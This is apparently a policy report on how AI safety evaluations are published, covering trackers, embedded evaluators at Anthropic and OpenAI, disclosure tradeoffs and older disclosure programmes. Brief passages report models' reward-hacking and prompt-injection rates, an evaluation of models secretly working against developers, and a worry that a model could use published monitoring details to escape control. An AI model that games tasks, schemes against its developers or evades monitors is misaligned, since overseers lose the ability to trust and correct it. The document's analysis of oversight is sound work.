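In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's time-horizon chart badly overstates what models can do in real research. He compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that OpenAI's measure of task length at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The objection is strong against using the time horizon to forecast when AI will replace researchers, but it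 matters less for comparing models that took the same tests. Naam could make little use of data from Anthropic because it had published nothing as detailed.

A newer tracker, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, covers conduct and safeguards. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched it on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it had developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. The benchmarks cover topics including prompt injection, chemical and biological risks, and reward hacking, which is cheating to score well on a task without completing it.

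iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google did best on prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts got control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

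Twenty-five scenarios are enough to tell a model at 1% from one at 60%, but not to rank the models near the top. Those models also have little room to improve, so the reward-hacking test may saturate quickly unless Gray Swan makes it harder.

Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, has full control over what it publishes and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. It lets anyone reuse the results. But it sells its services to companies it rates. Chowdhry names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Gray Swan's customers in *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform*. Gray Swan plans to use part of its new funding to strengthen its work with frontier laboratories. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is an OpenAI board member, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

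The results don't show obvious favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking, but Google led on prompt injection, where Nvidia's model came last despite the partnership. A poor result for a large customer will be a harder test of impartiality. Gray Swan plans to add models and benchmarks "as AI capabilities advance" but has set no dates.

Scorecards that grade a whole company are easier to sustain because they need no access to unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index repeatedly since December 2024. Outside experts assign the grades using public information and companies' survey answers. The index therefore doesn't depend on any one company's cooperation, but it can't reveal unpublished test results. OpenAI's own scorecard, the Safety Evaluations Hub, lapsed within about a year.

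| Series | Status in late 2026 | Funding | Access to models | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | New results in November after a long gap | Donations, with free model use from some companies | Public models, and some before release | METR for public models; companies may review confidential material |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Launched 1 December | Gray Swan, which also sells services to developers | Released models | Gray Swan |
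| Transparency Index | Third edition in December 2025 | University research centre | None needed | The researchers |
| AI Safety Index | New edition in summer 2026 | Non-profit | None needed | Future of Life Institute |
| Safety Evaluations Hub | Apparently lapsed | OpenAI | Full | OpenAI |

### Evaluators inside the companies

A tracker that tests public models misses those that companies use only internally. Until the autumn of 2026, evaluators could usually get access to such models only by letting the developer control what they published. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol, as they had its 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said the staff had not changed its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. It warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

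METR and Redwood Research got deeper access in the summer, when each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary two months after the visit ended, and the evaluators could not say what OpenAI had removed from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

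In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove information in a few narrow categories only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

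These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers told that an "independent evaluator" has approved a model therefore need to know which tier the evaluator is in.

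METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November, but METR had begun it in August under broader redaction rights. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The increase was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included unreleased models.

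But the public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally would. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

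OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praised the choice of organisations but concluded that their access fell well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
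| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Terms of publication not clear |
| Transluce, six weeks | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

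Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then see that a gap exists, but the restriction could still keep out evidence that exists only in employees' accounts.

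In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluation team and choose which employees the team may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms it criticises come from the announcements themselves. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and all three see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

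OpenAI says that each agreement gives evaluators the access their task requires. That may be true for a narrow technical question, but it is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, because evaluators who can look only where the company has agreed are unlikely to find what it missed or preferred not to discuss.

Staffing is a problem at both companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. The Hugging Face investigation supports his concern, because the outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to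 AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

None of the embedded evaluations forms a series yet. Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more lasting, but no law requires Anthropic to continue it.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Weaknesses may go unrepaired even after they are published. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, was the first large count of what happened after publication. It covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and independent organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a named model or developer that identified a possible safety hazard under the companies'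 own policies.

The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, counted only if it was public and the company said the finding had prompted it. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

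A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86% is not the share of dangers that companies ignored. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep a fix quiet, since describing it could help attackers get around it. The figure does show how seldom outsiders can confirm that a flaw was fixed. Even a public statement may not be enough. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws they found in the safeguards protecting its products, but neither had verified the fixes.

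Outside reports would be more useful if companies had to answer them by a deadline and evaluators could then repeat the test. The Harvard researchers recommend formal rules like these, drawn from oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system, in which independent auditors with secure access to private information check a company's safety claims as a whole, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends the lowest for frontier AI generally and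 the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The proposal also addresses results that go out of date. Every finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically once an important condition no longer held. Under this rule, an audit of the original GPT-5.6 Sol would have lapsed for ChatGPT in August. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management at regular intervals, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system automatically.

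To protect auditors from commercial pressure, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, public disclosure of payments and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, to supervise the auditors. Standard contracts would have prevented OpenAI from giving each of four evaluators different terms.

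Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that might be hired for such work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, though people with experience of these negotiations are also the most likely to know where the terms fall short. Broad checks of safety claims remain voluntary even in Illinois, where the required audits will cover only compliance with the law.

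## What are the reasons to publish less, and how are they answered?

Publishing test results can help attackers, competitors and opposing lawyers. It can also spoil the tests and take up the time of the people who run them. These are good reasons to leave some details out of a report or limit who reads it, but much weaker reasons to stop reporting on a schedule.

Two proposals try to meet these objections by giving different readers different amounts of detail. Kolt and colleagues (2024) would give training details only to governments and share risk findings more widely. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data and running evaluations. It includes models that are also on sale, because much of this work would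 otherwise go unreported. It weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing four kinds of information.

| Information | What outsiders gain | What the developer risks | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Warning of sudden jumps in ability | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up in response | Benchmark scores, with computing budgets only in rough summary |
| Usage | Knowledge of what a faulty model could damage, and how long it works without a human | Rivals copy its methods, and critics object to weak oversight | A public list of task types, with details for trusted outsiders |
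| Safety mitigations | Evidence that monitoring works, and a chance to find its flaws | Attackers learn how to get past it | A general public description, with specifics sent through secure channels |
| Governance | Knowledge of who can use the model and for what | Embarrassment if its rules are weak | A public summary and confidential reviews |

### Helping attackers

A report on safeguards can show attackers where those safeguards are weak, and a report on hacking tests can show which attacks a government knows how to detect. Merve Hickok, a critic of President Trump's June 2026 order on testing, accepts the second point. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the government's benchmark classified stops adversaries from working out what the government can and can't detect. Security was also the reported reason for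 halting the US testing centre's publications.

Charnock and colleagues add that the model itself could be an adversary. A model trying to escape its developer's control could use a published description of the monitoring system to evade that system.

They answer this by separating two kinds of safety measure. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing a specific weakness. Filters and monitors that catch individual violations need more protection, so a company should share details of them only with trusted outsiders, who can help find flaws. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

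Secrecy also keeps information from defenders. Hickok points out that under the June order, many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not know how models scored. A score alone can be enough for them to act on. After AISI's Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could warn businesses that their older risk assessments were out of date without anyone having to publish the attack.

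Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details must stay secret but argues there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. This is clearly right about the definition, but less clearly right about the criteria, because an exact threshold might reveal what the government can't measure.

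### Trade secrets

If a company discloses how much of its computing power goes to internal models, competitors can infer its priorities. Details of a new model could reveal a large training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues also see a danger to the public, because disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards automated AI research could push rivals to make the same shift. Disclosure might then speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Anthropic gave a similar reason in the autumn when it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

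Companies can reduce the risk by publishing later or less precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators how an internal model is related to public ones, then telling the public after a short delay. A company could publish only the relative change in its computing use, such as a doubling since the last report. If even that might encourage a race, it would give the figure only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

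Anthropic has disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to argue that every figure of this kind must stay secret.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the line between commercial and safety information is often unclear. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a valuable product feature and a safety measure. A company that decides alone which information is commercial can call an awkward safety finding a trade secret, so somebody outside the company needs to see what it removed.

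### Legal liability

A company that records a danger and releases the model anyway creates evidence for a future lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a company may avoid examining its internal rules too closely if it has to publish what it finds.

This objection is more serious than the one about trade secrets because it implies that a disclosure rule could leave everyone, including the company, knowing less. California's law is vulnerable to this problem, since a company can shorten its quarterly summary by assessing less.

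Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability arising from what it reports. They would model it on existing rules in environmental and financial regulation, and suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The protection should cover the act of reporting and not any harm the model later causes. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability for a danger by reporting it, even if it did nothing about it.

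A safe harbour removes a reason to avoid testing but doesn't make anyone test. Regulators could require testing by setting a schedule for the tests as well as the reports. Staying silent also carries legal risks, because California penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk and companies that sell shares must not mislead investors.

### Spoiling the tests

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, so if an evaluator publishes its questions and answers, a later model may reproduce the answers from its training data. Artificial Analysis more than doubled the share of secret material in its index for this reason. Tests of conduct have a similar weakness, because a model trained on a description of one staged opportunity to misbehave may recognise another.

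But this is a reason to keep questions, answers and full transcripts private, not scores. An evaluator can publish a few sample questions, the number of questions, the scoring rules and human scores on the same test, then release the rest when it retires the test.

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in private tests. Epoch AI could correct scores on ExploitGym only because the test's creators had disclosed that many of the tasks were probably impossible. An evaluator that keeps its questions private should therefore let at least one independent reviewer see them all.

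### Taking staff away from testing

Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views and not the company's, he argues from experience that burdensome commitments can divert safety-minded employees from their most important work. He adds that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, while others may turn against safety policies altogether.

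Karnofsky was writing about safety commitments in general, and he strongly supports the Risk Reports. His argument counts against reports that take a lot of work but give readers little information. Anthropic's early trouble with quarterly testing, which it later did every six months instead, is evidence that this can happen.

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a routine. Later reports should take less work because the company can reuse system cards and the confidential summaries it already sends to California. This is plausible, but they didn't analyse how many staff or how much time the reports would require.

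They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its internal models. To limit the work, they draw on a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that the depth of a report should depend on how much the risk has changed. A company with little to add could mostly reaffirm its previous argument that the model was safe enough, while a large jump in ability would call for a full report. If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

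- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A busy company could answer these in a few pages. With a report that short, the argument about staff time is less convincing for a large developer than for a small government centre that has to choose between testing and writing.

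### The cost of reporting first

A company that reports its failures gives critics material that a silent rival doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic drew press coverage by disclosing that its biological-weapons filters had been off for months on some platforms. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether they have made similar mistakes, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was the most careless company when it may only have disclosed more than the others.

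Rivals can also use an honest report as an excuse not to improve. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might point to the weaker internal rules a competitor has disclosed to argue that its own are good enough.

Kolt and colleagues suggest several ways to share the burden. Developers could jointly commit to reporting and each pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they reported in good faith. Only companies that contributed safety information would receive it from the others. Governments would know which company sent each report, but other developers and outside experts could receive some damaging reports without the company's name.

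Two of the ten authors on the paper by Kolt and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, according to its publication details, so the plan may reflect some knowledge of what companies would accept. But the anonymity would be weak, because only a few companies build frontier models, and Kolt and colleagues concede that the tests themselves may reveal which one wrote a report. The deposit would also need someone, preferably from outside the companies, to judge good faith.

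Companies that don't publish results already risk some damage to their reputation. Stanford's index, for example, gave xAI only 14 points out of 100 for transparency. But a low score probably worries a company less than headlines about bioweapons, so a legal duty on every large developer to report publicly is a better remedy. A duty to report confidentially wouldn't address this worry, because confidential reports attract no headlines.

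### What the public can still check

Redaction lets readers check the most, provided the publisher marks every gap. Readers can see where material is missing and judge whether the stated reason makes sense, but they can't tell whether the hidden evidence contradicts the conclusion. An outside reviewer with the full text can help with that. In a full review under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reviewer must say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden material matters to a disagreement with the company. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but it can check who paid for the review and what the reviewer was free to publish.

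Delayed publication eventually lets readers check everything, though possibly after the company has released the model. It works only if the publisher sets a date in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell a long delay from a decision never to publish.

If a report goes only to a regulator, the public can check only what the regulator confirms, which could include whether the report arrived on time and which models it covered. Under the US government's voluntary testing framework, neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

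Publishing a conclusion without the method is the weakest of these remedies. Readers can compare the conclusion with other evaluators' results and with how the model later behaves in use, but they can't tell whether the test was hard enough to find a problem. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside the company can check. GovAI has a similar reservation about Anthropic's Risk Reports, which still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

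### One finding and three groups of readers

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can take over a company's network, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The developer has discovered both the flaw, which the software's maker can fix, and the model's ability to find such flaws, which will remain after the fix.

Kolt and colleagues list who should receive such information. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would receive evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws. Only governments would receive more sensitive details, such as the locations of data centres used for training, and a company could share its findings about dangerous abilities with only certain agencies. The list omits the maker of the vulnerable software, which needs to know first. The following timetable includes the maker and uses illustrative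 dates.

| Date | Affected firms | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Software maker gets full details of the flaw | Cybersecurity agency gets the full result | Nothing |
| 15 March | Operators of important networks get a warning without the attack steps | Government testers get the model and repeat the test | Nothing |
| 31 March | Software maker reports progress on a fix | Agency gets the developer's plan for safeguards | Success rate, test conditions and whether the developer still plans a release |
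| 30 June | Software users have had time to install the fix | Agency gets results with and without safeguards | Scheduled report with an account of the flaw, the safeguard results and an outside reviewer's opinion |

The developer can publish the March statement before the flaw is fixed because the statement doesn't name the software. If the fix took longer than expected, the developer could leave the flaw out of the June report and still publish the rest on time.

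The dates would change if people could already use the model. The developer would then have to restrict the model's hacking ability at once, and could tell the public as soon as the restriction worked. If the developer planned to let anyone download the model, it would have to issue the warning before release, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Current law requires much less. A test result probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident in California if nobody was harmed. The state might learn of the result from the next quarterly summary, and the EU's AI Office might learn of it from a Model Report before the model went on sale in the EU. If the model was never released, the developer might never have to tell the public about the result.

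### When would it be right to end a schedule?

Concerns about attackers, trade secrets or test questions don't justify ending a reporting schedule, because a publisher can remove the sensitive material and still report on time. Even a one-page notice naming the models tested, the reviewer and the number of redactions would show that the work was continuing. The White House has also defended its secret framework on grounds other than security. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that a spokesperson said that even when things are unclassified, officials won't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone". Withholding unclassified material may be lawful in some cases.

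The risk of lawsuits justifies legal protection for honest reports. A shortage of staff can justify shorter or less frequent reports. It could justify ending a series if the reporting kept evaluators from testing dangerous new models and few people used the results, but the publisher should try shorter reports first.

A developer may also have reason to suspend confidential reports if the recipient can't keep them safe. Kolt and colleagues note that criminals could intercept the information and that a government office may be unable to protect or analyse it. A developer would be right to withhold the details of an attack from an insecure office until the office had fixed the problem, but could meanwhile send a summary that would be harmless if stolen.

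Unlike the other arguments for publishing less, the disadvantage of reporting first gives a company a selfish reason to stop even when its reports are useful and safe to publish. If every company acted on it, there would be no voluntary reports.

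## What kept older disclosure programmes alive, and what ended them?

Older disclosure programmes have lasted best where a law required them and organised groups wanted the data. Voluntary programmes have lapsed when a company changed owners or disliked what the data showed. But a legal duty can lose much of its value if officials are allowed to cut back the reports or keep moving the deadline.

### Why some disclosure rules improve and others decay

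Fung, Graham and Weil compared six American cases (five disclosure laws and one failed proposal) in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2002). They extended the comparison to 18 policies, 15 of them American, in *Full Disclosure* (2007). For each policy they looked at who had to disclose, who used the information, who fought over the rules and how the rules changed.

They call a policy sustainable if, over time, it covers more of the problem, its information becomes more accurate, and more people use the information. This is a higher standard than persistence, since a reporting series can continue without improving.

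They expect most policies to fall short. Legislators usually pass disclosure laws after a scandal, and public attention then fades. A few well-organised companies bear the costs of disclosure, while the people who benefit are so numerous and scattered that few will lobby to keep the rules strong.

This can change when users organise, as investors' associations and environmental campaigners do, or when the disclosers split because some of them find that better reporting helps them. Fung and colleagues add that people must also be able to understand the information and compare it using measures they agree on.

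Mortgage disclosure meets all these conditions. Since 1975 American banks have had to report where they lend. The law passed the Senate by only 47 votes to 45, and at first banks only had to keep the figures at their offices for anyone who asked. In 1977 Congress required banks to serve the communities where they operated, and regulators began to consider a bank's record of doing so when it wanted to merge. Community groups could use the figures to oppose a merger, which gave them a reason to study the data and demand more. In 1989 they won reporting on rejected applications and on applicants' race, sex and income.

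Banks' pledges to their communities rose from $8.8 billion in 1977–1991 to more than $1.09 trillion in 1992–2000. A wave of mergers explains part of the increase, and these figures count pledges rather than actual loans. But some banks became good at lending in poorer areas and occasionally supported the disclosure law in public.

The law kept American unions' financial reports going for more than 40 years without organised users, but hardly any of the members they were meant for read them. Unions have had to file yearly accounts since 1959, but for decades a member who wanted to read them had to visit a government office or pay by the page. Few groups inside a union were independent enough of its leaders to do this for everyone else. In 1997 the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests, although the law covered 13 million members. A government estimate in 2000 found that about a quarter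 of unions failed to file properly each year.

The failed proposal came from the Institute of Medicine, which in 1999 estimated that medical errors in American hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year and called for public reports on serious cases. The proposal stalled within months. Doctors' and hospitals' associations feared lawsuits and embarrassment, while patients had no comparable organisation. An error usually harms one person at a time, and many patients never learn of it.

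The theory fits these cases well, but Fung and colleagues developed it from the same cases and judged for themselves how much each policy had improved. They also concede that companies usually start to benefit only once a disclosure system exists or looks inevitable. A new programme therefore can't count on companies' support. The history of the toxic pollution register after 2002 is a better test of the theory.

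### The Toxics Release Inventory

Under the Toxics Release Inventory, American factories report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water or ground. Congress created it in 1986 as a small part of a law on chemical emergencies, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had to run the programme, saw it as burdensome paperwork. Manufacturers narrowed the requirement and won the right to estimate their releases and change their methods without notice.

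The reports cost companies money to prepare, but the harm to their reputations was greater. Journalists and community groups ranked factories by how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and large companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised deep cuts. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall may not have been real, because the companies estimated their own figures and almost nobody checked them.

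In 2002 Fung and colleagues thought pressure from environmental groups might keep the programme from eroding. They expected it to improve further only after a crisis or when a politician took up the cause.

EPA weakened the programme four years later. On 22 December 2006, it revised the requirements so that more factories could replace the detailed form with a short certificate, which doesn't state how much of a chemical they released, according to its *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*. For most chemicals, a factory had previously qualified if it released or otherwise disposed of no more than 500 pounds a year. The new limit was 5,000 pounds, of which it could release up to 2,000, according to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Rescinds the TRI Burden Reduction Rule*. The rule also allowed the certificate for some toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

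EPA defended the rule as a way to reduce the burden on industry, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, estimated that it saved each factory less than $900 a year. The reports still came out every year, but with less detail.

Congress cancelled the 2006 rule in March 2009, through a clause in a spending law that also barred EPA from using any money to carry it out. Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009) credits the clause to Senator Frank Lautenberg, who had also supported the original requirement in 1986. Turnbaugh (2009), in *House Spending Bill Would Restore Toxics Reporting*, welcomed the clause, which he described as "buried deep within the 1122-page document". His organisation, OMB Watch, ran a public database of the pollution figures and so had a stake in them. By late April EPA had restored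 the old limits, in time for the reports due on 1 July.

The forecast was half right. Organised users did not prevent the cut, but they kept attention on the issue until an ally in Congress could undo it. The statute also mattered, because EPA could cut back the reports but could not abolish the programme by itself. Elections helped as well, since Lautenberg's party had won control of Congress a few weeks before EPA issued the rule, and a president from the same party signed the reversal. Under a different president, factories might have kept using the short form for much longer.

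### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

EPA also runs the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which Congress ordered in 2008 and which has collected data since 2010 (ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*, 2026). About 8,200 large emitters have to report every year, normally by 31 March. EPA used their data to compile an inventory of greenhouse gas emissions that Chemnick calls the world's most complete (*EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026).

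In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the reporting duty permanently for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitter. The remaining category, oil and gas, would stay in the programme but stop reporting until 2034. EPA treated oil and gas differently because in 2022 Congress had tied that category's reports to a charge on methane emissions, which it postponed in 2025 until 2034. EPA considered itself free to drop the other categories.

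EPA argued that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment" and that ending most of it would save companies up to $2.4 billion. The first claim is true in the narrow sense that measuring emissions does not reduce them, but governments and companies need the measurements to decide which emissions to cut and to see whether the cuts have worked.

Many of the companies that would have saved money if EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme ended asked the agency to keep all or part of it. They used the data to meet foreign governments' requirements and to show that their products had a small carbon footprint, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). Santarsiero's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried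 to weaken the methane reports while saving the wider federal system it relied on. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, urged EPA to withdraw the proposal because they were concerned about investment in carbon capture and about American energy exports.

By late 2026 EPA had neither completed nor withdrawn the repeal, but it had twice postponed the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions. It first moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026, a delay that the National Association of Manufacturers had requested (NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future* (2026)). On 8 October, EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027. The reports on 2026 emissions are due 21 days later.

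EPA said it delayed reporting a second time because it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and its reporting software was not ready. It had also skipped the usual public consultation before changing the date, and two environmental groups sued on 22 October. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports these details and adds that the agency had reorganised the office in charge and lost nearly a quarter of its total workforce since January 2025.

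Companies must still report, and none is late, because EPA postponed the deadline each time before it arrived. But the public will have waited almost a year longer than usual for the 2025 figures, if they come at all. Officials can interrupt annual reporting this way without having to defend a repeal in court.

It is hard to say what has saved the programme so far. On 14 September 2026 EPA announced the repeal of its limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions, as reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* (2026). EPA could evidently finish a major climate repeal while the repeal of reporting remained undecided. Plausible explanations include support from business, a shortage of staff, and a decision to deal with power plants first.

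Some states have protected their own programmes better than others. California's rules refer to dated versions of the federal methods, so a federal repeal would not change them. New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without a date and could become unusable after a repeal. Colorado had relied on EPA's software, but when it was not ready, the state wrote its own forms and kept its October deadline.

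### Twitter, Meta and the Digital Services Act

Most disclosure by social media companies began voluntarily. Twitter published its first transparency report in 2012 and then reported about twice a year. The reports covered governments' demands for users' data and for the removal of posts, and later how Twitter enforced its own rules. Journalists, researchers and civil-liberties groups used the reports. Producing them took staff time, and publishing them could embarrass the company in front of governments and advertisers.

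Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed most of its employees and later renamed it X. Its last full report before the sale had come out in July. In April 2023 the company published a short post with a few figures for the first half of 2022, but it did not publish another full report until September 2024, 26 months after the previous one. By then X had dropped or rewritten several of its rules, so its new enforcement figures were hard to compare with the old ones. The new owner could let the reports lapse without any outside campaign against them.

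X did publish one kind of report during the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, required the largest services to report on how they moderate content, and X published its first such report in November 2023. X had the same owner and the same reduced staff throughout, so the legal duty explains why it published this report while neglecting its worldwide one. The European report was narrower and differed in content, but this is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers.

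Meta's case involves CrowdTangle, a tool rather than a report. Facebook bought it in 2016, and it let journalists and researchers see which public posts were getting the most reactions at any moment. In 2020 a reporter used it to publish daily lists of the most popular American links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected that reactions were a poor guide to what most people saw. The objection was reasonable, but the company was also tired of the press coverage.

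In August 2021 Facebook began its own quarterly report on the most widely viewed posts. The New York Times soon revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier edition and held it back. Its most viewed link was a news story about a doctor who had died after a Covid vaccination, which anti-vaccine campaigners had spread. Facebook released the edition after the Times article appeared. Although the series had a regular schedule, outsiders learned of the unwelcome edition only through a leak.

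Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, although researchers and campaigners had asked it to wait. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes some data that CrowdTangle lacked. But users have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify, so Meta cut off many of the users who had caused it the most trouble.

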